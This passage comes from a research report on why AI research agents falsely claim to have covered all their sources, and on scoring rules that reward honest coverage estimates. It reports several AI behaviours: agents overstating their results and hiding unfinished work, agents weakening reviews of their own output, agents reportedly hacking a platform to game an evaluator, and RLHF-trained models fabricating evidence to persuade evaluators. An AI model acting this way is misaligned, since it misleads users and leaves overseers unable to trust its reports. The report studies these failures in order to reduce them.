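### What graders notice and miss

A grader can catch a false claim only if it has something to check the claim against. *RubricAtlas* (2026) gives ten general rules for finding flaws in a report's argument. One is to check whether the evidence supports the scope and certainty of the conclusions. A judge applying this rule could catch a report that calls a review exhaustive after describing a single search. But the judge sees only the report material and has no web access. It could not catch the doctor's agent, because nothing in the agent's report contradicts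 its claim to have read all 150 records.

The judges also agreed poorly about which individual answers broke a rule (Cohen's kappa never exceeded 0.29), though they agreed much better about how often each agent broke it. Disagreement over individual answers matters more for training agents than for ranking them, because training depends on the score of each report.

Even a grader with the right information may not notice what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether language models could tell clean clinical notes from damaged copies. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when facts had been added or altered, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when facts had been removed, where 0.5 is chance. The best version scored 0.68 when the removed facts were critical, but still failed to detect many of these omissions. Clinical notes differ from research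 reports, so these figures cannot be used as estimates of d. They suggest, though, that graders will catch fewer omissions than false statements, which would make it safer for an agent to leave a gap unmentioned than to make a false claim.

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) also provides some evidence about B. It tests how well language models score research reports and sorts their mistakes into four types. The most common, at 63.5%, was judging a report on features unrelated to the rubric. The models often favored dense tables and figures and overlooked whether the data were correct or traceable. The claim "I read all 150 records" is a similar detail because it is precise and hard to check. The benchmark did not isolate such claims, so it doesn't show how much one adds to a score.

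In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes something closer to the full incentive. He often gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks and had other AI agents review the results. The reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor guides to real progress, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their achievements accomplished less but looked better. If graders in training make the same mistake, B is greater than dL. His account rests on his own experience, and he notes that his tasks were harder and less supervised than most.

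### One score for a whole run

The model in the doctor's example does not calculate B − dL before it writes. Training builds the habit instead. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the model after each run by adding up, over every step t, a term proportional to

(R − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here R is the run's score, b is a baseline such as the average score across many attempts at the same task, and the rest is the change to the model that makes the action aₜ more likely in the situation sₜ. Writing a word and sending a query both count as actions.

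The factor R − b is the same for every step in a run. Suppose a run scores 0.80 against an average of 0.70, and in that run the agent chose good queries, summarised 24 studies accurately and then falsely said that it had read every record. Training makes all three actions more likely, because each gets the same factor of 0.10. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that most benchmarks evaluate only the end result, which hides errors that build up along the way, such as a flawed plan. They therefore audit the full record of the run.

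One lucky run teaches the model little, because false claims also end some bad reports, and training then makes those claims less likely. Over many runs these accidents largely cancel out, leaving the average difference in score between reports that make the false claim and similar reports that admit the gap, which is B − dL. A single score for the whole run therefore doesn't create the incentive by itself. If graders caught and penalised most false claims, the same algorithm would teach the agent to avoid them, though more slowly than if graders scored the closing statement separately.

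### Search agents that answer too early

SeekBench, a benchmark from Shao and colleagues, provides some evidence of how such training affects search agents, and its main result counts against the simple argument. The team compared Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, with the same model given a few worked examples in its prompt and with four search agents that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The agents answered questions from seven existing benchmarks, producing 28,493 transcripts.

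Shao and colleagues used a language model to label whether the evidence from each search was clear and whether it was sufficient to answer the question. They call evidence good if it is both. An agent is overconfident if it gives a final answer without ever finding good evidence, and overcautious if it finds good evidence but gives no answer.

| | Overconfident | Overcautious |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
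| With worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

The trained agents answered prematurely much less often, the opposite of what we would expect if rewarding outcomes simply taught agents to bluff. Part of the reduction reflects a general reluctance to answer, since they also stayed silent more often when they had good evidence.

The answer key probably explains much of the rest. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% without it. A reward for correct answers therefore favours further searching, as it does for the doctor's agent when the grader has a list of all 40 studies. But an agent that answers without good evidence still has an 8.4% chance of earning the reward, and it would earn nothing by not answering. That would explain why the trained agents still answered prematurely in more than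 a third of cases.

Training helped less with the agents' reasoning about what they had found. The retrieved evidence supported 27% of reasoning steps in the model prompted with worked examples, a higher share than in any of the trained agents. The prompted model also did better on the steps where an agent assesses what it still doesn't know. An agent needs this skill to write an accurate coverage statement, and a reward for the right answer doesn't directly teach it.

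SeekBench is not a controlled test of the training argument. The four trained agents came from different projects, the models are small by current standards, and the questions call for short answers. None of the agents had to report how much it had searched. The results still show that the effect of an outcome reward depends on what the grader can check, so a finding about questions with known answers may not apply to open-ended reports.

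### Rival explanations

The model of B, d and L describes specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. If this is the cause, false claims should be common after training in which graders could not check coverage, and a developer should be able to reduce them by showing graders the transcript and penalising false statements. An agent that has learned to adapt its claims to its grader might also report more honestly when it believes that someone will check.

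Højmark and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct support for this account. Smyth and colleagues say this work indicates that models trained by reinforcement learning may increasingly adapt to what they think will earn a high score, sometimes at the expense of honesty. They also mention an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to game the program evaluating them. The incident shows how far agents can go to get a high score, but silently skipping 30 records is a much more ordinary failure and may have a more ordinary cause.

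Goal misgeneralisation can lead a model to claim completeness falsely even if training never rewarded a false claim. It occurs when a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations. In training, agents that finish their reviews may tend to score well and also say, truthfully, that they finished. A model could learn that good reports end with this claim without learning to make it only when the review is finished. It would then make the same claim after a longer task that it had not completed.

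If this account is right, false claims should appear mainly on tasks longer or less familiar than those in training, even if graders had caught every false claim they saw. They should also persist when the agent knows that someone will check, because they come from habit. OverclaimBench offers some support, since simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. But larger folders also take more work to finish, so specification gaming predicts the same pattern.

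Greenblatt offers a broader explanation, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking": a tendency, across many kinds of task, to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He doubts that it reflects a single coherent goal. He suspects that it is a mix of habits that scored well in training, and that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. If he is right, agents that falsely claim complete coverage should also show related behaviour, such as playing down problems and cheating without saying so, and all of it should be worst on the tasks that are hardest to check.

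Greenblatt reports that combination from his own use. Opus 4.5 often left parts of large tasks undone, especially the harder parts, and then said it had finished. Its reports listed everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and either left out what was missing or mentioned it where a reader might overlook it. When agents arranged reviews of their own work, they sometimes wrote instructions that made the review less critical. These observations fit his explanation well, but they are a weak test of it because he formed it from them.

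He is also unsure how far better incentives would help, because a tendency learned in some training tasks could spread to others. He gave about a 70% chance that the problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, but expected similar problems to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the quality of the work.

Limited ability might explain the same reports without any incentive to mislead. An agent that has opened dozens of files may lose track of which ones it read, or may stop because it wrongly thinks it has found everything relevant. Liu and colleagues found such mistakes in 1,267 documentation changes. In 33.1%, agents missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions. In 30.1%, they edited the first suitable page and left other affected pages out of date. Only 6.1% contained fabricated content, so the agents seem to have worked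 from incomplete information more often than they made things up.

If limited ability fully explained false claims of completeness, more capable models should make fewer of them, and some agents should make the opposite error of saying they had skipped files they had opened. OverclaimBench provides mixed evidence on the first prediction. Claude Opus 5 misled the user in 59% of its incomplete reviews, against 83% for the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, but all three GPT-5.6 models did so in at least 90%. The data cannot show whether agents make the opposite error, because Smyth and colleagues put every run that touched all the files into a single category, whatever the report said about coverage.

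A more specific version of the same idea is that models stop early as their context window fills. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context. Opus 4.6, which has a window of a million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), tended to declare tasks finished after roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. A folder can therefore fit into the window and still be long enough to trigger early stopping. This might matter for OverclaimBench's folder of mathematical proofs, which fills most of the smallest window, but it is a less convincing explanation for the other four folders.

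Training may cause agents to stop early near the context limit. Greenblatt suggests that a penalty for length, or the risk that a run fails if it exceeds the context window, could teach an agent to finish early. In the model, both reduce the net benefit of further search. They explain why an agent would stop, but not why it would claim its research was complete, since it could still report that it had stopped early.

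Greenblatt found that a model typically admitted at once that its work was incomplete when he asked whether it had completed all its instructions. An agent that had lost track of its work should have found the question harder to answer. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because the question may have prompted the agent to compare its work with the request for the first time. That would suggest the agent lacked a habit of checking its work, rather than having learned to conceal gaps.

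OverclaimBench cannot distinguish between these explanations. Smyth and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any, so they could not observe how changing the reward changes the reports. Comparing released models is a poor substitute, because they also differ in size, training data and surrounding software. More than one cause may also contribute to the same run. For example, an agent that has lost track of what it read still has to write something about coverage, and training may have taught it that a claim of completeness scores better.

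## Do users and raters prefer confident claims of completeness?

Claiming to have read all 150 records raises a report's reward only if the people judging it respond well to the claim. Experiments suggest that people favour confident answers and visible signs of thoroughness. But these experiments varied tone, training or citations rather than statements about coverage, so we can only infer how much, if at all, people prefer reports that claim to be complete.

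### How approval becomes a reward

Raters can score each answer on a scale, say from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two. To turn choices into a reward, developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B))),

where u is how good the rater thinks an answer is and β is how consistently the rater picks the one they think better. The model that developers fit to these choices, called a reward model, estimates u. Anything that reliably sways raters raises the estimate, whether or not it makes the answer better.

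Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and how the reward model predicts that person would judge it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raises the predicted judgment, but may or may not improve the other two.

Ordinary users also rate answers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages the model saw, and that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on this feedback.

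Approval can shape a model even if its training uses no ratings. A developer that tries two versions on its customers and releases the more popular one selects for whatever made it popular. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes a similar process in which companies choose between training methods based on how the resulting models behave in use. If users can't tell that a model skipped records, neither kind of selection will remove the skipping.

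### A rater who sees only the report

Suppose a rater scores the doctor's agent from its report alone. A review's value equals its recall, so finding all 40 eligible studies is worth 1 and finding 24 is worth 0.6. Finding the other 16 takes extra time, which counts as a loss of 0.1. The rater doesn't know how many eligible studies exist, so a list of 24 presented as complete looks as complete as a list of 40. The rater gives any claim of completeness a 90% chance of being true and assumes a recall of 0.6 if the claim is false.

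| What the agent does | True value | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Finds all 40 studies and says the review is complete | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Finds 24 and says the review is complete | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Finds 24 and admits the gap | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The finished review is best for the doctor, but the false claim gets the highest rating. With β set to 5, the rater would choose the false claim over the admission in 86% of comparisons. In the earlier model's terms, B is large and d is zero.

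Even a sceptical rater can reward false claims of full coverage. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, at most 47% of claims to full coverage were true. A rater who knew this and gave the claim a 47% chance of being true would still value it at 0.79, well above the admission of partial coverage, because the review might be complete. More scepticism would not make this rater prefer a review that really was complete to one that falsely claimed to be, because the two look equally complete and the complete one took longer. Seeing both lists side by side would help, since the rater could tell from the list of 40 studies that the list of 24 was incomplete. But two attempts by the same model may well stop at a similar point.

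Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever run has the higher expected value under that belief. They prove that standard training favours the behaviour that looks best to the rater, because it treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything.

They define two ways this can go wrong. An agent shows "deceptive inflation" if it leads the rater to overestimate its work by more than the truly best behaviour would, and also looks better overall. The false claim in the table is an example, because it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 0.36 and the apparent value from 0.86 to 0.96, compared with the finished review. An agent shows "overjustification" if it reduces the rater's underestimates but does less valuable work as a result, for example by spending its time documenting its searches instead of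 running more of them.

Their theorem assumes that a given state of affairs always looks the same to the rater. If the truly best behaviour is not among those that look best, and training finds one that does look best, that behaviour must show at least one of these two faults.

The theorem describes the end point of ideal training with unlimited comparisons, so it doesn't predict how far a real model will move in that direction. It also assumes the rater doesn't know the agent's habits, because an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaved could correct for everything the report left out. The theorem's formal model also doesn't cover an agent that tells the rater what it did. A saved report could count as part of what the rater observes, as a log file does in the examples, but the theorem applies more directly to hiding a gap than to lying about one.

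Lang and colleagues also tested a remedy in simulation by building the rater's blind spots into the training method. Ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour in all four test cases. The corrected method chose the right one in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The method requires information about what raters believe about the things they can't see. The researchers could specify those beliefs for a simulated rater, but a developer would have to guess them for real raters.

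### Assertive answers and overlooked errors

The rater in that model weighs limited evidence sensibly, but real raters also respond to tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found this with language models that are now long out of date. The researchers had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers authoritative and others cautious. Crowdworkers, who could consult Google or Wikipedia, marked the errors. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers more carefully.

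| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often. Answers rated more assertive also got higher marks for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68), and the cautious answers got the lowest marks. In a separate part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score more than any other fault, and far more than a factual error did. A rater might see "I did not open 30 of the 150 records" as a partial refusal, though the study did not test sentences like this.

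These figures may not apply directly to coverage statements. The cautious models were told to write "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", which changed what they said as well as how they said it. They refused 24% of requests, against 3.5% by default, and the table leaves refusals out. Their answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. Moreover, an admission of incomplete coverage need not sound unsure. "I opened 120 of the 150 records" is as assertive as "I read all 150", and a rater who dislikes vague hedging may not mind a precise statement of what was left unread.

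The link between tone and ratings also varied by model. Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than Llama 2 13B at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made Llama 2 more assertive, but the comparison is only weak evidence for this because the two models differ in many other ways.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of training directly. In one task, a small model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the story but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to the same 250 questions from the models before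 and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had written them.

The story task used two reward models. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with the model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and by 6.0 points with the model fitted to judgements of similar question-answering. On the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases.

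Evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes after the models were trained. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena reward, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the other reward model. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the story, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

In the later paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge these results. They examined the code and found that it cut each story off after about 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story at all, so training could only teach a model to sound right.

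Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, giving both models the full story and making other changes, including replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original setup. They repeated only one of the three experiments, and without human evaluators, so their result weakens the original finding but does not overturn it. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

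The flaw in the experiment is informative about coverage claims, because a reward model that never saw the story is in much the same position as a rater who never saw the transcript. Even if the setup was a poor imitation of good training on reading questions, it may have been a fair imitation of how people judge research reports. The rerun offers only mixed support for this reading. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts but kept the newer model, training lost most of its benefit and the model learned little beyond guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

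### Citations as a sign of thoroughness

A long list of sources also suggests that an agent has searched widely. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes in the spring of 2025 from people who had put their own questions to two anonymous search-enabled models. They then extended the formula for pairwise choices to estimate how features of an answer correlated with winning.

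Answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.209. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with a one-unit advantage in citations on the study's normalised scale would win about 55% of the time. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334, but it was less than half that when users wanted a simple fact.

In about 800 conversations, the team used a language model to check whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had almost the same, at 0.27. Users could have checked these citations by clicking the links, but they have no such way to check the 30 records an agent didn't open, so they are unlikely to do better at judging coverage.

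Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Better models may both cite more and write better answers. Part of the preference is also reasonable, as one model won 63.9% of its contests when set to retrieve more web content and 57.6% at a medium setting. Users also considered more than the number of links, since reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cited fewer sources than similar models but took the top three places.

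None of these studies held a report fixed and varied only its closing statement, so that some raters read a claim of completeness, others an admission of gaps, and others nothing about coverage. That experiment would address the question most directly. Hosking and colleagues changed content along with tone, Wen and colleagues changed the whole model, and in Search Arena the answers differed in many ways at once. The most recent study used models from early 2025, whose answers were much shorter than a modern research report. On present evidence, raters probably reward the appearance of thoroughness, but a plain statement of what an agent left out might lower its ratings a lot or hardly at all.

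### Why silence passes for completeness

A suspicious reader could treat a missing coverage statement as a warning. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed a well-known argument, called unravelling, that readers should do this.

Suppose five agents have covered 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their material, and each can either state its true coverage or say nothing. If all five say nothing, a reader will assume the average, 60%, so the agents at 100% and 80% gain by stating their coverage. The average among the silent agents is then 40%, so the agent at 60% gains by stating its coverage too. That lowers the average to 30%, and the agent at 40% does the same. Only the agent at 20% stays silent, so the reader can infer its coverage.

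This argument implies that a research agent's omissions would fool nobody only if three conditions hold. First, statements must be truthful, but an agent that has covered 20% of the material can claim 100%. Second, the reader must know that the agent has the information, which is true for known gaps but not for unknown ones. Third, the reader must think about coverage, and someone absorbed in the findings of 24 studies may not.

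People don't treat silence as a bad sign as much as they should, even when conditions are close to ideal. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a simple game. A sender saw a secret number and either revealed it truthfully or stayed silent, and a receiver then guessed the number. Both knew that receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones. Senders revealed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence and guessed too high.

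Receivers did better when they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Users of research agents seldom get any, because nothing alerts them when the agent misses a study. They may also not realise that the agent benefits from looking thorough, whereas the receivers knew what the senders wanted. Both differences suggest that users will be more trusting than the receivers were, though a game about secret numbers can't show by how much.

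An example from Lang and colleagues shows how such trust could feed back into training. An agent installs software, and the rater reads a log of the results. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log may mean that the installation failed and the agent hid the errors, or that the agent never attempted it. If the rater considers a hidden failure unlikely enough, training favours hiding the errors. In simulations, the agent's behaviour switched at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

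Raters who are too suspicious also create bad incentives. In a companion example, a successful installation leaves the log empty by default. A rater who thinks the empty log means the agent did nothing will reward it for producing a long log, even though the rater would rather not read one. A research agent trained by such raters might make its findings hard to find by describing every query it ran.

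### Commercial pressure in both directions

Users who catch a false claim have reason to distrust every other report from the same product, and catching one may not take long. The doctor's agent found 24 eligible studies among the 150 records it opened and missed six among the 126 it didn't open. If the doctor reran the searches and screened 20 of the unopened records at random, the chance of finding at least one missed study would be about 65%. Finding one would disprove the claim "the review includes every eligible study", but it wouldn't discredit a report that had warned about the unopened records.

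Professional users have the strongest reasons to check whether an agent's research is complete. A doctor who publishes a review or a lawyer who files a brief is responsible for what it leaves out, and may well pay more for an agent that reports where its search stopped. Firms that buy research tools for many employees can also test them before signing a contract. Such customers give developers a reason to build agents that disclose gaps, which a casual user's thumbs-up does not, though how much they would pay for that disclosure is unknown.

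That pressure acts slowly, because users rate a report when they read it and may learn of a missed study months later or never. Paid raters usually have no stake in the report after they rate it. Even the doctor's spot check could not reveal the ten studies that the searches never returned. A product that claims completeness can therefore win approval long before users lose any trust in it.

Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to fix the versions of the problem that are easy to notice and measure, but doubts that it will fix the rest. He gave a 45% chance that the behaviour he saw would be almost completely gone within a year on tasks like his. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. If he is right, fewer reports will have gaps, but those that do may be no more candid about them. Smyth and colleagues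 saw the same pattern when they made agents delegate their reading to subagents.

Greenblatt's doubts rest on how companies are likely to go about it. They can improve a model on tasks where they can verify the result, but those gains may not carry over to work that is hard to check. They might also train on real usage, which would target the failures customers encounter. Companies also have some incentive to describe their models favourably, which Greenblatt suggests may be one reason Anthropic's published assessments of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 looked better than his own experience.

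Skipped files are an awkward case for this forecast. A developer can count them automatically from the transcript, as OverclaimBench does, but a customer who reads only the report would not know to complain. Whether the market corrects the problem may therefore depend on whether developers, or professional buyers who can insist on access, choose to look at the transcripts.

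## Can an agent be rewarded for stating its coverage accurately?

The doctor's agent can work out its coverage from its transcript, but it can only estimate its recall. A developer can reward honest estimates with a suitable scoring rule. The mathematics of such rules is simple, but finding the true recall to score the estimate against is much harder.

### A statement that can be scored

The word "comprehensive" is almost impossible to score because it doesn't say what the agent was looking for or what share of it would be enough. "Some studies may have been missed" fails for the opposite reason, since it is true of nearly every search. A statement with enough detail to score might look like this:

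> "I looked for randomised trials of the treatment in adults, published by the end of 2025. I searched three databases on 1 October, which returned 150 records, and opened 120 of them. I found 24 eligible trials. I estimate that these are 60% of all that exist, and I am 90% confident that the true share is between 40% and 80%."

The first sentence defines what the research was meant to cover. Without it, recall has no denominator, and the agent could raise its recall afterwards by narrowing the question. The second sentence discloses the known gap, and the last one estimates the unknown gap and gives a range.

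An agent's statements about its coverage are calibrated if they are right on average, which can't be judged from a single report. Among all the reports that state a recall of 60%, the true recall should average 60%, and nine in ten of the 90% ranges should contain the true figure.

Calibration isn't enough, however. An agent whose recall averages 60% could write "60%" at the end of every review and be perfectly calibrated, but no user would learn whether their own review was more complete than the others. A good scoring rule also has to favour estimates that distinguish thorough reviews from incomplete ones.

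### Why squared error rewards honesty

Let q be the recall the agent states and r the true recall, and let the reward be

−(q − r)².

The agent doesn't know r, but it has some expectation m of it, with variance v. Its expected reward is then

−(q − m)² − v.

The agent can't change v by choosing a different q, so it does best by stating m, the recall it expects. Suppose it thinks its recall is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. If it states 60%, it loses 0.04 either way. If it states 80%, it loses nothing half the time and 0.16 the other half, or 0.08 on average. A rule under which an agent does best by stating what it expects is called a proper scoring rule. This one also favours informative estimates, because an agent that can tell its good reviews from its bad ones has a smaller v.

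Now add a grader who likes completeness and gives a bonus of βq. The expected reward becomes

βq − (q − m)² − v,

which is highest at q = m + β/2. With β = 0.4, an agent that expects a recall of 60% does best by stating 80%. It loses 0.04 for inaccuracy, but its bonus rises by 0.08. Once β reaches 0.8, the same agent should claim 100%.

The rest of the reward must therefore not depend on the stated figure. A developer could remove the coverage statement before a rubric grader sees the report and score the statement separately. The reward can safely depend on true recall, since the agent can raise it only by finding more studies.

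The agent also needs a reward for coverage itself. If it were rewarded only for the accuracy of its estimate, it could run no searches, state a recall of zero and get a perfect score. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses squared error as the whole reward for agents that search for information and then forecast real events. That works because the agents have no influence over the events, whereas a research agent helps determine the recall it is estimating.

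Proper scoring rules also exist for ranges. For a 90% range, a standard rule gives the agent a penalty equal to the width of the range plus 20 times the distance between the true value and the range, if the true value falls outside it. If the true recall is 60%, a range of 40% to 80% gets a penalty of 0.4, and a range of 70% to 80% gets 0.1 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.1. The agent minimizes its expected penalty by choosing a range that it believes the true recall has a 5% chance of falling below and a 5% chance of exceeding.

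### Estimating recall from two searches

An agent still needs a way to estimate its coverage. One option is an ecological method that C. G. J. Petersen devised in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) applies it to literature reviews.

Suppose the agent searches twice, by different routes. The first search finds 20 eligible studies, the second finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The first search found half of what the second one found, so it probably found about half of everything, which suggests that there are 40 studies in total. In general,

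total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both.

The two searches together found 24 different studies, so the estimated recall is 24/40, or 60%.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that the second search is no more likely to find a study the first one found than any other study. Suppose instead that the second search uses much the same terms as the first and finds 12 studies, 8 of which the first also found. The agent has still found 24 studies, but the formula now gives a total of 20 × 12 / 8 = 30 and a recall of 80%. If there are really 40 studies, independent searches of these sizes would share about 6. These two share 8 because both find the studies that use the usual terms and miss the ones that don't. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails worst in this situation, when some items are much harder to find than the rest and both searchers miss them.

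Rewording its own query is therefore a poor way for an agent to run a second search. Following citations from the studies already found would be better, since a paper with an unusual title may still appear in a reference list.

Estimates based on small numbers are also imprecise. Webster and Kemp derive formulas for the average number of missed items and its standard deviation. For the first pair of searches, these give about 21 missed studies with a standard deviation of 18, so recall within one standard deviation ranges from 38% to 89%. For the second pair, they give about 8 missed studies with a standard deviation of 6, so the misleading estimate also looks more precise.

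The method gives much narrower ranges when reviewers find hundreds of papers. In one medical review, two reviewers found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common. Webster and Kemp estimate that together they missed about four and found between 97.6% and 99.5% of the total. But both reviewers screened the same sample of just over 8,000 papers, so the estimate doesn't cover any paper outside it. Two agents screening the doctor's 150 records could produce an equally high estimate, which would not account for the ten studies that no search returned.

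Reviewers sometimes test their searches against a list of papers they already know to be relevant, and these tests can be used to roughly check the formula. *Evidence of anticipatory forest use behaviours under policy introduction* used a list of 24 articles. Citation chasing found 17 of them and a database search found 12. Together they found 20, or 83%, so nine articles must have appeared in both searches. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 23 articles and a recall of 88%. That recall is only five percentage points too high, and Webster and Kemp's warning would lead us to expect an error in that direction. Two of the four missing articles weren't indexed in any bibliographic database, so no database search could have found them.

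A list of known papers is a fair test of a search's coverage only if nobody has tuned the search to find those papers. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure* reports "96.7% comprehensiveness" because its searches retrieved 29 of 30 benchmark articles. The team had refined its search terms until they retrieved those articles, so the figure is a poor guide to how many of the other relevant articles the search found.

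### Statistical stopping rules

A searcher can also use an estimate of recall to decide when to stop. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (Loe and Jensen, 2015) reports that most researchers rely on gut feeling, though some clinical researchers have used the overlap method as a stopping rule.

Random sampling is an alternative when the agent has a list of records it hasn't opened. Suppose an agent has found 24 eligible studies and has 30 records left. It opens 20 of them at random and finds none eligible. If two of the 30 were eligible, the sample would have about a 10% chance of missing both, (10/30) × (9/29). The agent can therefore be roughly 90% confident that it has missed at most one, which means a recall of at least 24/25 within the records returned. In the doctor's case, where six of the 30 were eligible, a sample of 20 would turn up about four, and the agent would have reason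 to continue.

Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, when they search a company's files for documents they must hand over in a lawsuit. They draw a random sample from the documents their software has set aside as irrelevant and count how many are relevant.

Sampling takes a lot of work when relevant records are rare. If 10,000 records remain and a random 300 contain nothing eligible, the agent can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rest are eligible. That still leaves room for about 100 eligible studies, far more than the doctor's review needs in total.

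Software for medical reviews tries to save effort by ranking records and stopping when the remaining ones seem unlikely to be relevant. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* describes the weaknesses of several such rules. One rule stops after half the documents. It worked in its designers' experiment, but they had to know which documents were relevant to develop it. Another lets the user set a target for recall but not a level of confidence. When its designers set the target at 95%, the median recall fell short on two of their four datasets. A research agent that stops after ten fruitless queries is following a rule of this kind, usually one that nobody has tested.

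### Training search agents to state their confidence

Several groups have trained language models with proper scoring rules. Most of this work concerns a model's confidence that its answer is right, not recall, but it shows what happens when a model's reward depends on an estimate it makes about its own work.

The problem seems to be worse for agents that search. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the stated confidence of the small model Qwen2.5-3B, with and without tools, on questions it got wrong in every setting. On a set of everyday factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% when it answered from memory, 90% when it could search and 95% after reinforcement learning with search. On competition mathematics, a tool for running code had the opposite effect, and confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% to 87% after training.

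Xuan and colleagues suggest that the act of searching the web makes a model more confident because a search returns something whether or not it is useful, while faulty code produces an error message. But they tested the tools on different kinds of question, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the tool.

The team then trained three small models to answer questions with the help of a search engine over Wikipedia and to state a confidence from 0 to 100%. The baseline was Search-R1, a method that rewards correct answers in the right format and ignores confidence. Its first alternative used the reward

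c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second, which the team calls a margin-separated reward, gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, then adjusts each for confidence.

The table shows results on SimpleQA-verified, a benchmark that none of the models was trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence.

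| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct answers only | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| | Squared error | 21.2% | 0.027 |
| | Margin-separated | 36.6% | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers only | 40.7% | 0.441 |
| | Squared error | 24.4% | 0.050 |
| | Margin-separated | 40.9% | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correct answers only | 42.2% | 0.287 |
| | Squared error | 33.1% | 0.036 |
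| | Margin-separated | 41.8% | 0.106 |

Both rewards greatly improved calibration. Scaling down the baseline's confidence after training helped much less, leaving errors of 0.583, 0.385 and 0.254. But the squared-error reward, unlike the margin-separated one, made the models worse at answering.

This may be because the first reward gives an agent little reason to work on hard questions. An agent that honestly states its chance p of being right can expect a reward of p², so raising p from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03, compared with 0.10 if the reward counted only correct answers. When the two confidence terms in the margin-separated reward have equal weight β, the expected reward is p + βp², so raising p always adds at least as much as it would if only correct answers counted.

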